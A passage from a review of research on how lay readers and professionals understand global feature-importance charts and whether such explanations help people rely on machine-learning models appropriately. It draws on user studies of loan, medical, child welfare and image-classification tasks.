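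A lender deciding which data to pay for, or a regulator checking what a scoring system mostly relies on, needs an average across the population. An average is less suited to an applicant or a patient, who can't tell from the chart how far their own case departs from it. With a heterogeneity score beside each bar, they would have some warning, but someone would also have to explain the score.

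## What lay readers understand from the chart and what they wrongly infer

Understanding an importance chart can mean several things. A loan applicant may be able to read what it shows, for instance that income has the longest bar. They may recognise what it does not show, such as whether a higher income raises or lowers the score. Or they may be able to predict what the model will do with a particular application. People can have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own test. All three count as objective understanding, because a researcher can mark the answers right or wrong. Felt understanding is a person's own report that they understand, usually given as a rating, and it can be high even when their answers are wrong.

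Few experiments have tested global charts on lay users. Much of the evidence comes from charts that explain single predictions, and only some of it applies to global charts.

### Finding the longest bar

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a global importance chart on 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The chart described a model that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to sort people into high or low risk of a chronic disease. Half the participants saw charts for a small decision tree and half for a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The researchers chose simple models to be sure the charts were faithful, so that any mistakes would come from the readers.

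Each participant also saw three other explanations: the model itself, a map of how one person's prediction changes with two measurements, and a counterfactual statement. For each explanation, they judged one statement that the explanation could settle, choosing between "true", "false" and "cannot infer". With the importance chart, 68% answered correctly, compared with 85% for the map, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. Guessing would give 33%. The chart was therefore easier to read than the full model, although the full model contains more information. Some of the statements about the chart required more than finding the longest bar. For one, people had to see that a measurement the model never used could not affect anyone's prediction.

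People do well when they only have to name the most important feature. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public and medical students four explanations each of a cancer risk score for invented patients. Among the public participants, 72% named the most important feature correctly at least three times, as did 86% of the students.

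### Direction and addition

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of drawing the SHAP values of a single prediction. In the bar chart, bars to the right raise the prediction and bars to the left lower it. A waterfall plot places the same bars end to end, from the average prediction to the one being explained. A force plot puts them in a single strip, with the features that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

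The researchers ran two experiments with 546 participants in total, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Participants answered nine questions about one house using one type of chart, and then nine about another house using a different type. Two of the nine concerned rank, such as which feature contributed most. Four concerned direction, and three concerned addition, such as the combined effect of two features on the price. The researchers' statistical model of the first experiment implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

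| Chart | Rank | Direction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Scores did not differ significantly between the bar chart and the waterfall plot, even though the waterfall plot is designed to show addition. People did worse with the force plot, mainly when they saw it first. In the second experiment, the researchers redrew the waterfall and force plots to remove some confusing design choices, but this brought no notable improvement, though the force plot's disadvantage was less clear. They tentatively recommend bar charts. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI scored slightly lower.

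The drop in accuracy from questions about rank to questions about direction and addition is much larger than any difference between charts. Some of the drop reflects hard questions. One asked for the minimal set of features that would put the price above a given figure, and 52% would have been right if the researchers had ignored the word "minimal". But leaving out the two hardest questions did not substantially change the results.

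The high scores for rank probably apply to global charts too, because finding the longest bar is the same task. The scores for direction and addition do not, because the bars of a global chart have no sign and do not add up to anyone's prediction. Readers can misread the direction shown on a local chart, but a global chart shows no direction, so any direction they name must come from somewhere else. Collaris and colleagues leave global charts to future work.

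### Noticing what is missing

Xuan and colleagues also gave participants a second statement that each explanation could not settle. For the importance chart, it said that increasing two of a person's measurements, such as BMI and insulin, would increase their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer". About 20% of participants gave that answer for the chart, according to the study's regression estimates. This was significantly worse than the 39% who answered the corresponding question correctly for the counterfactual, the explanation with the best results. Roughly two-thirds of people could read the chart, but about four in five drew a conclusion that it did not support. People who did well on the first kind of statement did no better than others on the second.

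"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Some may have assumed that a survey question must have an answer. Others may have used what they already knew, such as the link between high BMI and diabetes. A sensible model probably reflects this link, so many of the answers marked wrong could have been true of the model. The study cannot distinguish either group from participants who thought a long bar meant that higher values were worse.

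Collaris and colleagues found the same habit with local charts. Asked how the predicted price would change if a feature increased, 91% of participants said it would rise or fall. The right answer was that they could not tell, because a SHAP value compares the house's actual value with the average and does not show the effect of a further change. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime lowers house prices. Common sense is often right, but it cannot reveal when a model behaves unexpectedly, and finding this out is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation.

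People can also misunderstand what the numbers mean. Rago and colleagues explained the cancer score with two methods, SHAP and a simpler one called Occlusion-1, which replaces one feature at a time with a healthy baseline value and records how much the predicted risk changes. Each explanation included a short description of its percentages, and on the next page participants had to pick the correct description from four options. For SHAP, an estimated 32% of the public and 24% of the medical students chose correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The only result clearly better than chance was the medical students' score with Occlusion-1, at about 39%. The researchers accept that the task may have been too hard.

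One of the wrong options was that a percentage is the portion of the risk associated with the feature. In an example from the study, a 65-year-old patient had a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%. Occlusion-1 assigned 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. These add up to more than 80 points because each figure is how far the risk would fall if only that feature changed, and the model predicts a high risk only when several of these features occur together. Someone who named difficulty swallowing as the top feature would pass the first test but could still believe that it accounted for nearly all of the risk.

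### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, the most demanding test, people guess the model's output for new cases. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which uses this test, describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied how people tried to work out a whole model's behavior from local explanations. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online unsupervised. Most had no practical experience of AI. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red cells marked facts that had raised the risk and blue cells marked facts that had lowered it, with darker shades for larger SHAP values. Participants could bring up other requests or invent their own.

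They then took an eight-question test. Six questions asked them to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five bands, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66. Both groups did better than the 1.86 expected from guessing, but still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud. They scanned the colours for patterns, then focused on cases that did not fit. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. To remember what they had seen, some made up rules from a few cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. They missed that another feature had also contributed. Some assumed that an effect must keep going in the same direction, so if two dependants changed the risk one way, one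 dependant would change it the same way but less. When the model broke this pattern, they called it illogical.

Even when a global chart does the generalising for them, readers can misjudge what the model will predict. The closest test is Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap*, a small study of 16 people with graduate degrees. Along with local explanations and short texts, participants saw a global display of the spread of SHAP values for every value of every feature, which they could still see while they guessed the model's predictions for six fairly typical loan requests. Six of the 16 did worse than random guessing would on average. Eleven had said beforehand that they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those eleven beat random guessing.

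The display used box plots, which only six participants knew how to read, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the failures. A bar chart would be easier to read, but it would give people less information for making predictions because it would not show the direction or size of effects.

### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overrate how well they understand the way things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil described it in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower once they had to explain them. Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion by asking participants to rate their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant participants thought they knew the relative importance of the features, which is what a global chart would tell them.

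The online group rated themselves at 4.33 after seeing only predictions. The explanations raised this to 4.75. Their rating hardly changed when they described the model in their own words or took the test, but it fell to 3.64 when they saw their test results. The supervised group started at 4.60, dropped to 3.95 when they had to describe the model, and ended at 3.73. Over the whole procedure, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online participants lowered their ratings.

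Some of this fall in ratings could be disappointment at a low score on a hard test, but because the scores were low, the later ratings were probably more accurate. The online group spent 3.8 minutes on the explanations, compared with 9.8 for the supervised group, and noticed the gaps in their understanding only when someone pointed them out. Most people who see an importance chart on a lender's website will be in a similar position, but they won't get feedback on what they misunderstood.

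In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people who correctly judged what the importance chart showed were more confident than those who did not. But for the statement that the chart did not give enough information to judge, the people who drew an unsupported conclusion were the more confident group. Participants also rated the chart as easier to understand than the counterfactual or the model itself.

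Felt understanding is some guide to actual understanding. In the house price experiments, people who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly. But a change in presentation can raise felt understanding without any evidence of better comprehension. In the cancer study, members of the public rated their understanding of Occlusion-1 explanations at 6.55 out of 10 for written sentences and 5.49 for charts, while medical students rated the two formats about the same. For the SHAP charts, the public's average rating was 5.62 and the students' was 6.18. Yet participants were no better at recognising what the percentages meant for Occlusion-1 than for SHAP. There was no written version of SHAP, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the text from that of the method.

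Some recent studies measure perceived understanding without testing comprehension. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to explanation charts increased both perceived understanding and perceived trust, and that the two increases were associated. Without a comprehension test, we cannot tell whether the text informed people or merely reassured them.

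Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, come closer to studying the global chart. They asked ten novices and ten experts to produce and interpret explanations in DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. All participants succeeded with permutation importance, compared with 90% for partial dependence and 80% for SHAP. However, an attempt counted as a success if the explanation appeared on the screen and the participant interpreted it aloud, even if the interpretation was wrong. Everyone had also first watched a video on how to read each chart.

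The participants also agreed strongly that the explanations showed how accurate the model was (median rating 5 out of 5), although none of the three methods shows this. They may have been thinking of the model's results, which they had looked at earlier in the session. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did, but with ten people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

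### When income has the longest bar

People can read a simple chart correctly and still draw conclusions about the model that the chart doesn't support. Suppose a refused applicant correctly sees that income has the longest bar and concludes that a higher income would have got them the loan. That conclusion depends on three things the chart doesn't show: that the model treats a higher income as a lower risk, that it does so at their level of income and with the rest of their application, and that the difference is large enough to cross the lender's cutoff.

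The share of refused applicants who would be right depends heavily on the cutoff. In the credit example, a cutoff of 0.5 refuses 52 of every 100 applicants. Of those 52, 48 have a low income and no bankruptcy, so 92% of the refused applicants would be right. A cutoff of 3 refuses only the 4 applicants with a bankruptcy, and all of them would be wrong.

Background knowledge can help readers infer the direction of a feature's effect. For example, they can reasonably assume that a high income rarely counts against a loan applicant. Such assumptions are less safe for other features. *φ-Table* (2025) simulated data in which some features pushed the outcome steadily one way, while others had a symmetrical curved effect or affected the outcome only in combination. Many of the features that SHAP ranked near the top had no single direction, so readers would be wrong to infer either "more is better"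 or "more is worse" for them.

Researchers make this mistake too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists misreadings from published research, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. That interpretation is reasonable for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case. Collaris and colleagues point out that LIME's weights approximate how the prediction responds to a small change. Software often draws LIME weights and SHAP values as similar bars, so readers cannot tell from the chart which interpretation applies.

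Even an accurate account of the model would not fully answer the applicant's question, because changing one feature in real life can change others. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job also resets the number of years with their current employer, which may make the model's prediction less favorable.

If reading the chart correctly includes knowing what it leaves out, only about one in five participants in the chronic disease study did so. By that standard, the chart is not simple for most people.

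A follow-up study, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), suggests how designers might help readers avoid unsupported conclusions. The researchers interviewed nine people about explanations of decisions on credit card limits. When an explanation lacked information they wanted, they often filled the gap with a plausible assumption without noticing. More explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The researchers then built a chatbot that told people why the explanation they were looking at could not support their conclusion before offering one that could answer their question. In an experiment with 316 participants, this made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

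For the refused applicant, this would mean stating that the bars do not show how a higher income would affect the decision, then giving a counterfactual for their own application. But the experiment used only local explanations and an interactive chatbot, and none of these studies tested whether a printed note under a global chart would work as well.

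## Whether the chart helps people rely on a model at the right times

A loan officer can read an importance chart correctly and still approve the wrong applicant because the model recommended approval. Organisations that show these charts usually want people to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Few experiments have tested whether a global chart helps people do this, so much of the evidence again comes from explanations of single predictions.

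### Trusting a system and trusting a prediction

People rely on a model when they follow its advice in a decision, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured behaviour because earlier work had suggested that the trust people report may not reliably predict what they do.

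Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the model is. System-level calibration helps people decide whether to use a model at all. For example, a hospital choosing between two risk scores should trust the more accurate one more. Case-level calibration helps them decide whether to follow the model's advice about a particular patient. A clinician may know that a model is right in three cases out of four without knowing which three. If the clinician follows a random three-quarters of its yes-or-no recommendations and rejects the rest, 62.5% of the decisions will be right (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75% if the clinician follows every recommendation.

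Suppose a model gives advice on 100 cases with two options each and is right in 75. The table shows how often people follow its advice with and without an importance chart. The numbers are invented.

| | Without a chart | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model when it is right | 60 of 75 (80%) | 69 of 75 (92%) |
| Follow the model when it is wrong | 15 of 25 (60%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 20 points | 8 points |
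| Right decisions out of 100 | 70 | 73 |

Because there are only two options, people who reject wrong advice end up with the right answer. People make 60 + 10 = 70 right decisions without the chart and 69 + 4 = 73 with it. Their accuracy goes up even though they have become worse at telling good advice from bad, because the chart made them follow the model more often and the model is usually right. If the model were right in only 50 of the 100 cases, the same rates of following right and wrong advice would give 60 right decisions without the chart and 54 with it.

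In this example, over-reliance (following wrong advice) rises from 60% to 84%. The chart prevents nine rejections of right advice and causes six acceptances of wrong advice, so people are better off without it if accepting wrong advice does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception with a model's help. The model was right 87% of the time, and people on their own only 51%. Explanations made people more accurate, but also more willing to accept the model's advice whether or not it was correct. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the model alone did better than both the unaided person and the person working with the model. An overall gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence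 that an explanation improves judgment, and experiments need to count decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

### What a chart that never changes can contribute

A global chart has the same bars for every case, so it cannot by itself show which predictions are wrong. A loan officer who had only the chart would have the same reason to trust the model's advice about each of 100 applicants.

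Defenders of the chart can reply that loan officers also know things about the applicants. If the chart has no bar for employment status, and the officer knows that an applicant lost their job last week, the officer has a reason to doubt a favourable prediction for that applicant. The chart can also give the officer a reason for doubt when the model seems to overweight a feature. If "years at current address" has the longest bar, the officer might discount a refusal for someone who has just moved to be near a sick parent.

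Rejecting the model's advice when it doesn't use a relevant fact can improve decisions, but only if the model is usually wrong in those cases. Suppose 15 of the 100 applicants have recently lost a job, which the model doesn't take into account, and the model is wrong about 10 of them. An officer who rejects its advice for those 15 and follows it for the other 85 makes 80 right decisions, five more than the model alone. If the model is wrong about only 5 of the 15, the chart looks the same, but the officer's policy gives only 70 right decisions.

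Because features carry overlapping information, leaving out an important one may reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 72 people recruited online predicted who had a high income in the Adult census data, using eight facts such as age and occupation. For half the participants, the model did not use marital status, the most important of the eight. The researchers told them so, and labelled marital status on the screen as extra information for them. These participants relied on the model about as much as the others did. They were right to, since it was correct 83% of the time on test data, compared with 84% for the full model. But they would have done the same if they had ignored the omission, so the result does not show that they considered it.

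Noticing a conflict with the model can also make decisions worse. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model to judge which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also received SHAP explanations. The researchers argue that when a feature's role contradicts a counsellor's beliefs, the explanation can draw attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones. They found that such conflicts were associated with worse decisions. The explanations were local, but a surprising bar at the top of a global chart could plausibly distract people too.

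The case for the chart is stronger when people are deciding whether to adopt the model. If the longest bar belongs to a patient's record number, or to a test that doctors order only after making the diagnosis, a hospital has good reason to reject the model without looking at any predictions. A sensible-looking chart is weaker evidence in the model's favour. As in the credit example, an inaccurate model can have the same SHAP chart as an accurate one, so the hospital also needs figures on how often the model is right.

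### Global importance against three alternatives

Wang and Yin (2021) tested the chart most directly in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, comparing it with three other explanations on two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. The researchers wanted one task people felt they knew something about and one they did not. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

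There were five groups for each task:

- a control group, which saw the model's predictions without explanations
- feature importance, the global ranking
- feature contribution, a local explanation of the current prediction
- nearest neighbours, which are similar cases from the data
- counterfactuals.

After a tutorial, each participant worked through 32 cases, some with high model confidence and some with low. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and any explanation, and then gave a final answer. At the end, they answered factual questions about the model and rated how well they understood it.

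Wang and Yin judged each explanation by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, whether it helped them recognise when the model was uncertain, and whether it supported calibrated trust. In assessing trust, they distinguished appropriate trust from trusting the model too much or too little.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, none of the four explanations improved trust calibration on the forest task, and many met none of the three standards. On the more familiar reoffending task, feature contribution met more of the standards than the other explanations. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, although the paper notes that people are thought to explain decisions in a similar way. An extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments with a simpler and a more complex type of model. Feature contribution kept its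 advantage on the reoffending task even with the more complex model.

These results fit the argument that an explanation helps only people who already know something about the subject. Most people have some idea whether a long criminal record should raise a defendant's risk, so they can object when a local chart gives it too much weight, but few have a view on how elevation or soil should affect the odds of finding spruce. The global ranking also requires knowledge of the subject, and people must then work out what it implies for the case in front of them. This extra step may be why the local explanation did best, though the experiments do not isolate its effect.

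The familiar task may still make explanations look more helpful than they are. Participants said they knew more about reoffending, but feeling informed about it is different from being able to predict it. Many lay users of real systems are also closer to the participants who looked at forests. A refused loan applicant, for example, knows their finances well but knows little about which facts predict default.

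### What child welfare screeners found helpful

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, worked with child welfare screeners in the United States, who read reports of possible abuse and choose which ones to investigate. A county in Colorado was introducing a model that uses 461 features to predict how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and gives the result as a score from 1 to 20. Teams of screeners spend five to ten minutes on each case.

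The researchers first gave 19 social workers and supervisors the scores for past cases. The teams tended to ignore a score that conflicted with their own view. In interviews, they said it would help to know how important each factor was to the prediction, so they seemed to be asking for an importance chart.

Zytek and colleagues then built a tool with four kinds of explanation. One page listed the SHAP values for the current case, and another let screeners change up to four facts and see the new score. A third showed what past children with the same score had in common and how many were later removed from home. The fourth was a global chart of permutation importance. In the main study, 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists made decisions on seven case descriptions paired with artificial data and reported which pages had helped.

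| Explanation | Helpful to screeners (73 case analyses) | Helpful to scientists (75 case analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Local contributions | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Changing the facts | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global importance | 0% | 0% |

No one said the global chart helped them. When the screeners saw an early version, they called it intuitive but thought it had too much information to be practical during a decision, and they suggested using it for training instead. Training is a suitable use for an explanation of the whole model, and this result does not count against using the chart to decide whether to adopt the model.

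The comparison slightly favored the local page, because it opened by default. The percentages are also based on what people said they found helpful. The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the local explanations could have made people more comfortable without making their decisions more accurate.

The reason screeners gave most often for trusting the model more was that it agreed with them, which is a poor basis for catching their own mistakes. They said they trusted it less when the information seemed inconsistent or when the model left out an important factor they knew about. So experts do sometimes notice omissions, as defenders of the global chart hope, but these screeners did not need the chart to do so. The study also can't show whether the model was wrong in those cases.

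The scientists, who had no experience in child welfare work, reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One scientist wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case and would therefore defer to the model completely.

### Local explanations against "model-centric" ones

A more recent comparison may not settle whether local or global explanations are better for reliance. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job applicants. All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a local chart of feature contributions, and the others saw what the researchers call a model-centric explanation.

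When the model was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high for people with local explanations as for people with model-centric ones, in an analysis of 1,066 decisions. For a typical participant, the regression implies that accuracy rises with local explanations from about 49% to 59% when the model has low confidence, and from about 73% to 81% when it has high confidence. Cau and Spano describe the increase as about 6%. But when the model is right, a correct decision is one that follows the model, so this result alone cannot show whether people used better judgment or trusted the model more.

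Cau and Spano analysed 133 decisions in which the model was wrong and had low confidence, and grouped people by need for cognition, a personality trait measuring how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations reduced over-reliance among people low in this trait and increased it among people high in it. The researchers suggest that concrete details discouraged the first group from copying the model, while the second group thought about the details and persuaded themselves to agree with it.

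This reversal is best treated as a lead for further research, because it rests on few decisions and the statistical evidence only just passes the usual threshold (p = 0.041). The percentages in the text are also far lower than those that follow from the regression table, whose baseline is the hiring task.

| Group | Over-reliance given in the text | Over-reliance implied by the regression for hiring |
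|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition, model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low need for cognition, local | 11% | 62% |
| High need for cognition, model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High need for cognition, local | 24% | 80% |

The reversal goes in the same direction in both columns, and the lower figures may describe the loan task or some average of the two tasks. But a designer would want to know whether a typical participant copies a wrong and uncertain model one time in four or four times in five.

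Another problem is that "model-centric" did not always mean global. In the loan experiment, the model-centric explanation was a set of Anchor rules. These are if-then statements, such as "if credit history is good and income is above a certain level, the model approves", that are meant to hold for cases resembling the one on the screen. Researchers usually class them as local explanations, so for 146 of the 242 participants, the comparison was between two local explanations in different formats. The hiring experiment did include global summaries, as rules or descriptions of the model's behaviour, but not a ranked bar chart.

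The analysis also omits people who received no explanation, so we cannot tell from it whether either kind of explanation improved on the prediction alone. The original report of the loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), used SHAP bar charts, rules and counterfactuals. Cau and Spano report that people found the feature-based charts more familiar, but the charts did not significantly improve their performance. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy when the model was right, even though people rated them harder to understand.

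### Whether advice changed the decision

Cau and Spano counted a decision as over-reliance whenever it matched the model's wrong answer. This can overstate the model's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake without it. A better method is to record people's decisions before and after they see the model's prediction.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) used this method with 274 participants who identified birds in photographs. It adapted two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they start out wrong and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the model is wrong. Higher scores are better on both, and someone who always follows the model scores 100% on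 the first and 0% on the second.

The model was right about 7 of the 12 birds (58%), close to the accuracy of people working alone. One group saw only the model's suggestions. A second also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the model, a third saw two similar photographs from its training data, and a fourth saw similar photographs with highlighting.

| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
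|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Every group's final accuracy was higher than both its initial accuracy and the model's. But the researchers found no benefit from any kind of explanation over advice alone. The groups that saw examples followed wrong advice more often, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand. This suggests that an explanation can improve people's understanding of a model while making them worse at judging when to rely on it.

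An earlier paper, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), found instead that examples reduced over-reliance and helped people do better than they or the model did alone, while feature-based explanations led people to over-rely on wrong predictions. The results for examples may differ because that study showed labels with its examples, whereas Casolin and colleagues left them out. An unlabeled photograph of a similar bird mostly shows that the bird looks familiar, but a label can also show that the model misjudged that bird, which gives people a specific reason to doubt the current prediction.

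In both studies, feature-based explanations did not help people resist wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues report a similar finding by Schemmer and colleagues, that feature explanations made people more likely to accept right advice but no more likely to reject wrong advice. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people had some ability to tell when a model was right, but that adding an explanation did not significantly change it.

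However, in five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Casolin and colleagues also describe, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy enough to understand, and people used them more when good performance earned more money. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the consequences of being wrong. A global importance chart takes little effort to read, but to check a prediction with it, the loan officer still has to look up the applicant's details, decide which of them the model has misjudged, and guess how much difference that makes.

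### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right. Unlike a global chart, it differs from case to case, so it is directly relevant to whether to follow the advice. In their census experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested such a score by telling participants how many times out of ten the model was correct about similar people. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, eight from each of five levels of confidence. They were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time on the same cases.

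Without the model's confidence score, participants relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. With the score, they relied on it noticeably more when its confidence was above 80%, and perhaps a little less when it was below 60%. The score helped participants adjust their reliance from case to case, even when they had to decide whether to hand a case to the model before seeing its prediction.

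However, their final decisions were no more accurate. People already mostly agreed with the model when its confidence was high, so they had little to gain from trusting it more. The cases where its confidence was low were usually hard for people as well.

A score that separates good advice from bad improves decisions only if people can do better than the model where its advice is bad. In a variation on the earlier example, the model is confident in 50 cases and right in 45 of them, and unsure in the other 50 and right in 30. Following it everywhere gives 75 right decisions. Someone who follows it only when it is confident gets those 45 right, plus however many of the other 50 they can solve alone. If they solve 35, the total is 80. If they do no better than a coin flip, it is about 70. Zhang and colleagues expect larger benefits where experts and models make different mistakes.

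They also tested local explanations in the same setting, showing nine more participants SHAP bars for each prediction. In theory, a chart in which no feature stands out might warn people that a prediction is uncertain. But participants relied on the model about as much as those with no extra information, at every level of confidence, and their decisions were no more accurate. With nine people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, if local bars do not reveal when a prediction is uncertain, a global chart seems unlikely to, since its bars are the same for every prediction.

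Confidence also had a larger effect than the type of explanation in Cau and Spano's analysis. When the model was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, compared with 1.46 for a local explanation. Part of this difference may be due to the confident cases being easier, which can't be ruled out because every participant saw a confidence score.

Confidence scores can also mislead, because a model can assign a high score to a wrong prediction, and many models are systematically overconfident. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence matched how often it was right. A lender or hospital would need to do the same before showing scores to anyone, and to keep checking as its applicants or patients change.

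### Showing uncertainty and admitting limitations

Some global displays do include information about reliability. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested one with 196 German speakers, who played an entrepreneur choosing a system to recognise handwritten digits. The display, Unsupervised DeepView, is a map on which each dot represents an image of a digit. Its colours show where the model is certain and where it is unsure or easy to fool. The map appears beside examples of images the model is certain or uncertain about, so the display combines a global view with a local one.

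One hundred participants used the display to compare two models with identical accuracy figures. The better model had far fewer uncertain images, all of them badly written digits, while the worse model's predictions were uncertain even for digits that anyone could read. Participants' trust was calibrated at the level of the system: they gave the better model an average rating of 2.91 and the worse one 3.51, on a scale from 1 (most trust) to 6 (least trust).

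Plain numbers can do this too. All 196 participants also compared two models based on their scores on two accuracy tests. The first model scored 99% and 80%, and the second scored 95% and 90%. Participants trusted the second model more, whose accuracy dropped less between the tests. They were no more satisfied with the map than with the numbers, and some found the map's background colours confusing.

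Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 had relied on how much certainty or uncertainty the map showed, and 29 on whether the labels on the example images made sense. Relying on the amount of certainty worked here because the better model was also more certain. It would fail with a model that was confidently wrong, whereas checking the examples might reveal the errors. An ordinary importance chart shows neither the model's certainty nor labeled examples.

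An easier approach is to tell people about a model's weaknesses before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and a model that judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. For each of 15 lesions, participants saw the model's melanoma score, a reliability score that was low for images unlike those in its training data, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated how accurate it was.

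The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of uncertain ones, and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the model's prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

Only the warning about the limitation made a reliable difference, and it did so only for ratings of single cases and only in comparison with the group that saw no examples. Whether the warning affected calibration depended on how the researchers measured the model's performance. General trust in the system did not differ between the groups once the researchers accounted for how trusting people were to begin with. Whether the examples showed the model at its best or at its worst also made no difference.

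What people saw during the task seemed to matter more than the introduction. There were five sets of 15 lesions, and the model did better on some than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the model was doing.

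Some of that 31% may come from how the researchers measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's trust and the model's performance on the set that the person saw. Someone who always rated their trust at 70 out of 100 would be 10 points off if the model was right about 80% of the set, and 30 points off if it was right about 40%. The set would then explain that person's calibration perfectly, even though they had paid no attention to it. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

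People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. They never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants found out after every case whether the model had been right, but those who saw no confidence score still relied on the model about as much when its confidence was near chance as when it was near certainty.

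## How a chart can win trust for an unfair model

A lender that publishes an importance chart usually hopes that people will trust its model more. If the model treats some applicants unfairly, that extra trust is misplaced, and an explanation can create it in three ways. It can misrepresent the model, for instance by showing a long bar for a feature the model ignores. It can be accurate but leave out something important, such as the model's use of race. Or it can be accurate and complete but persuade people through its appearance or irrelevant detail. A false explanation needs a better method, an incomplete one needs more information, and a persuasive one may need less detail.

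### Explanations that are false about the model

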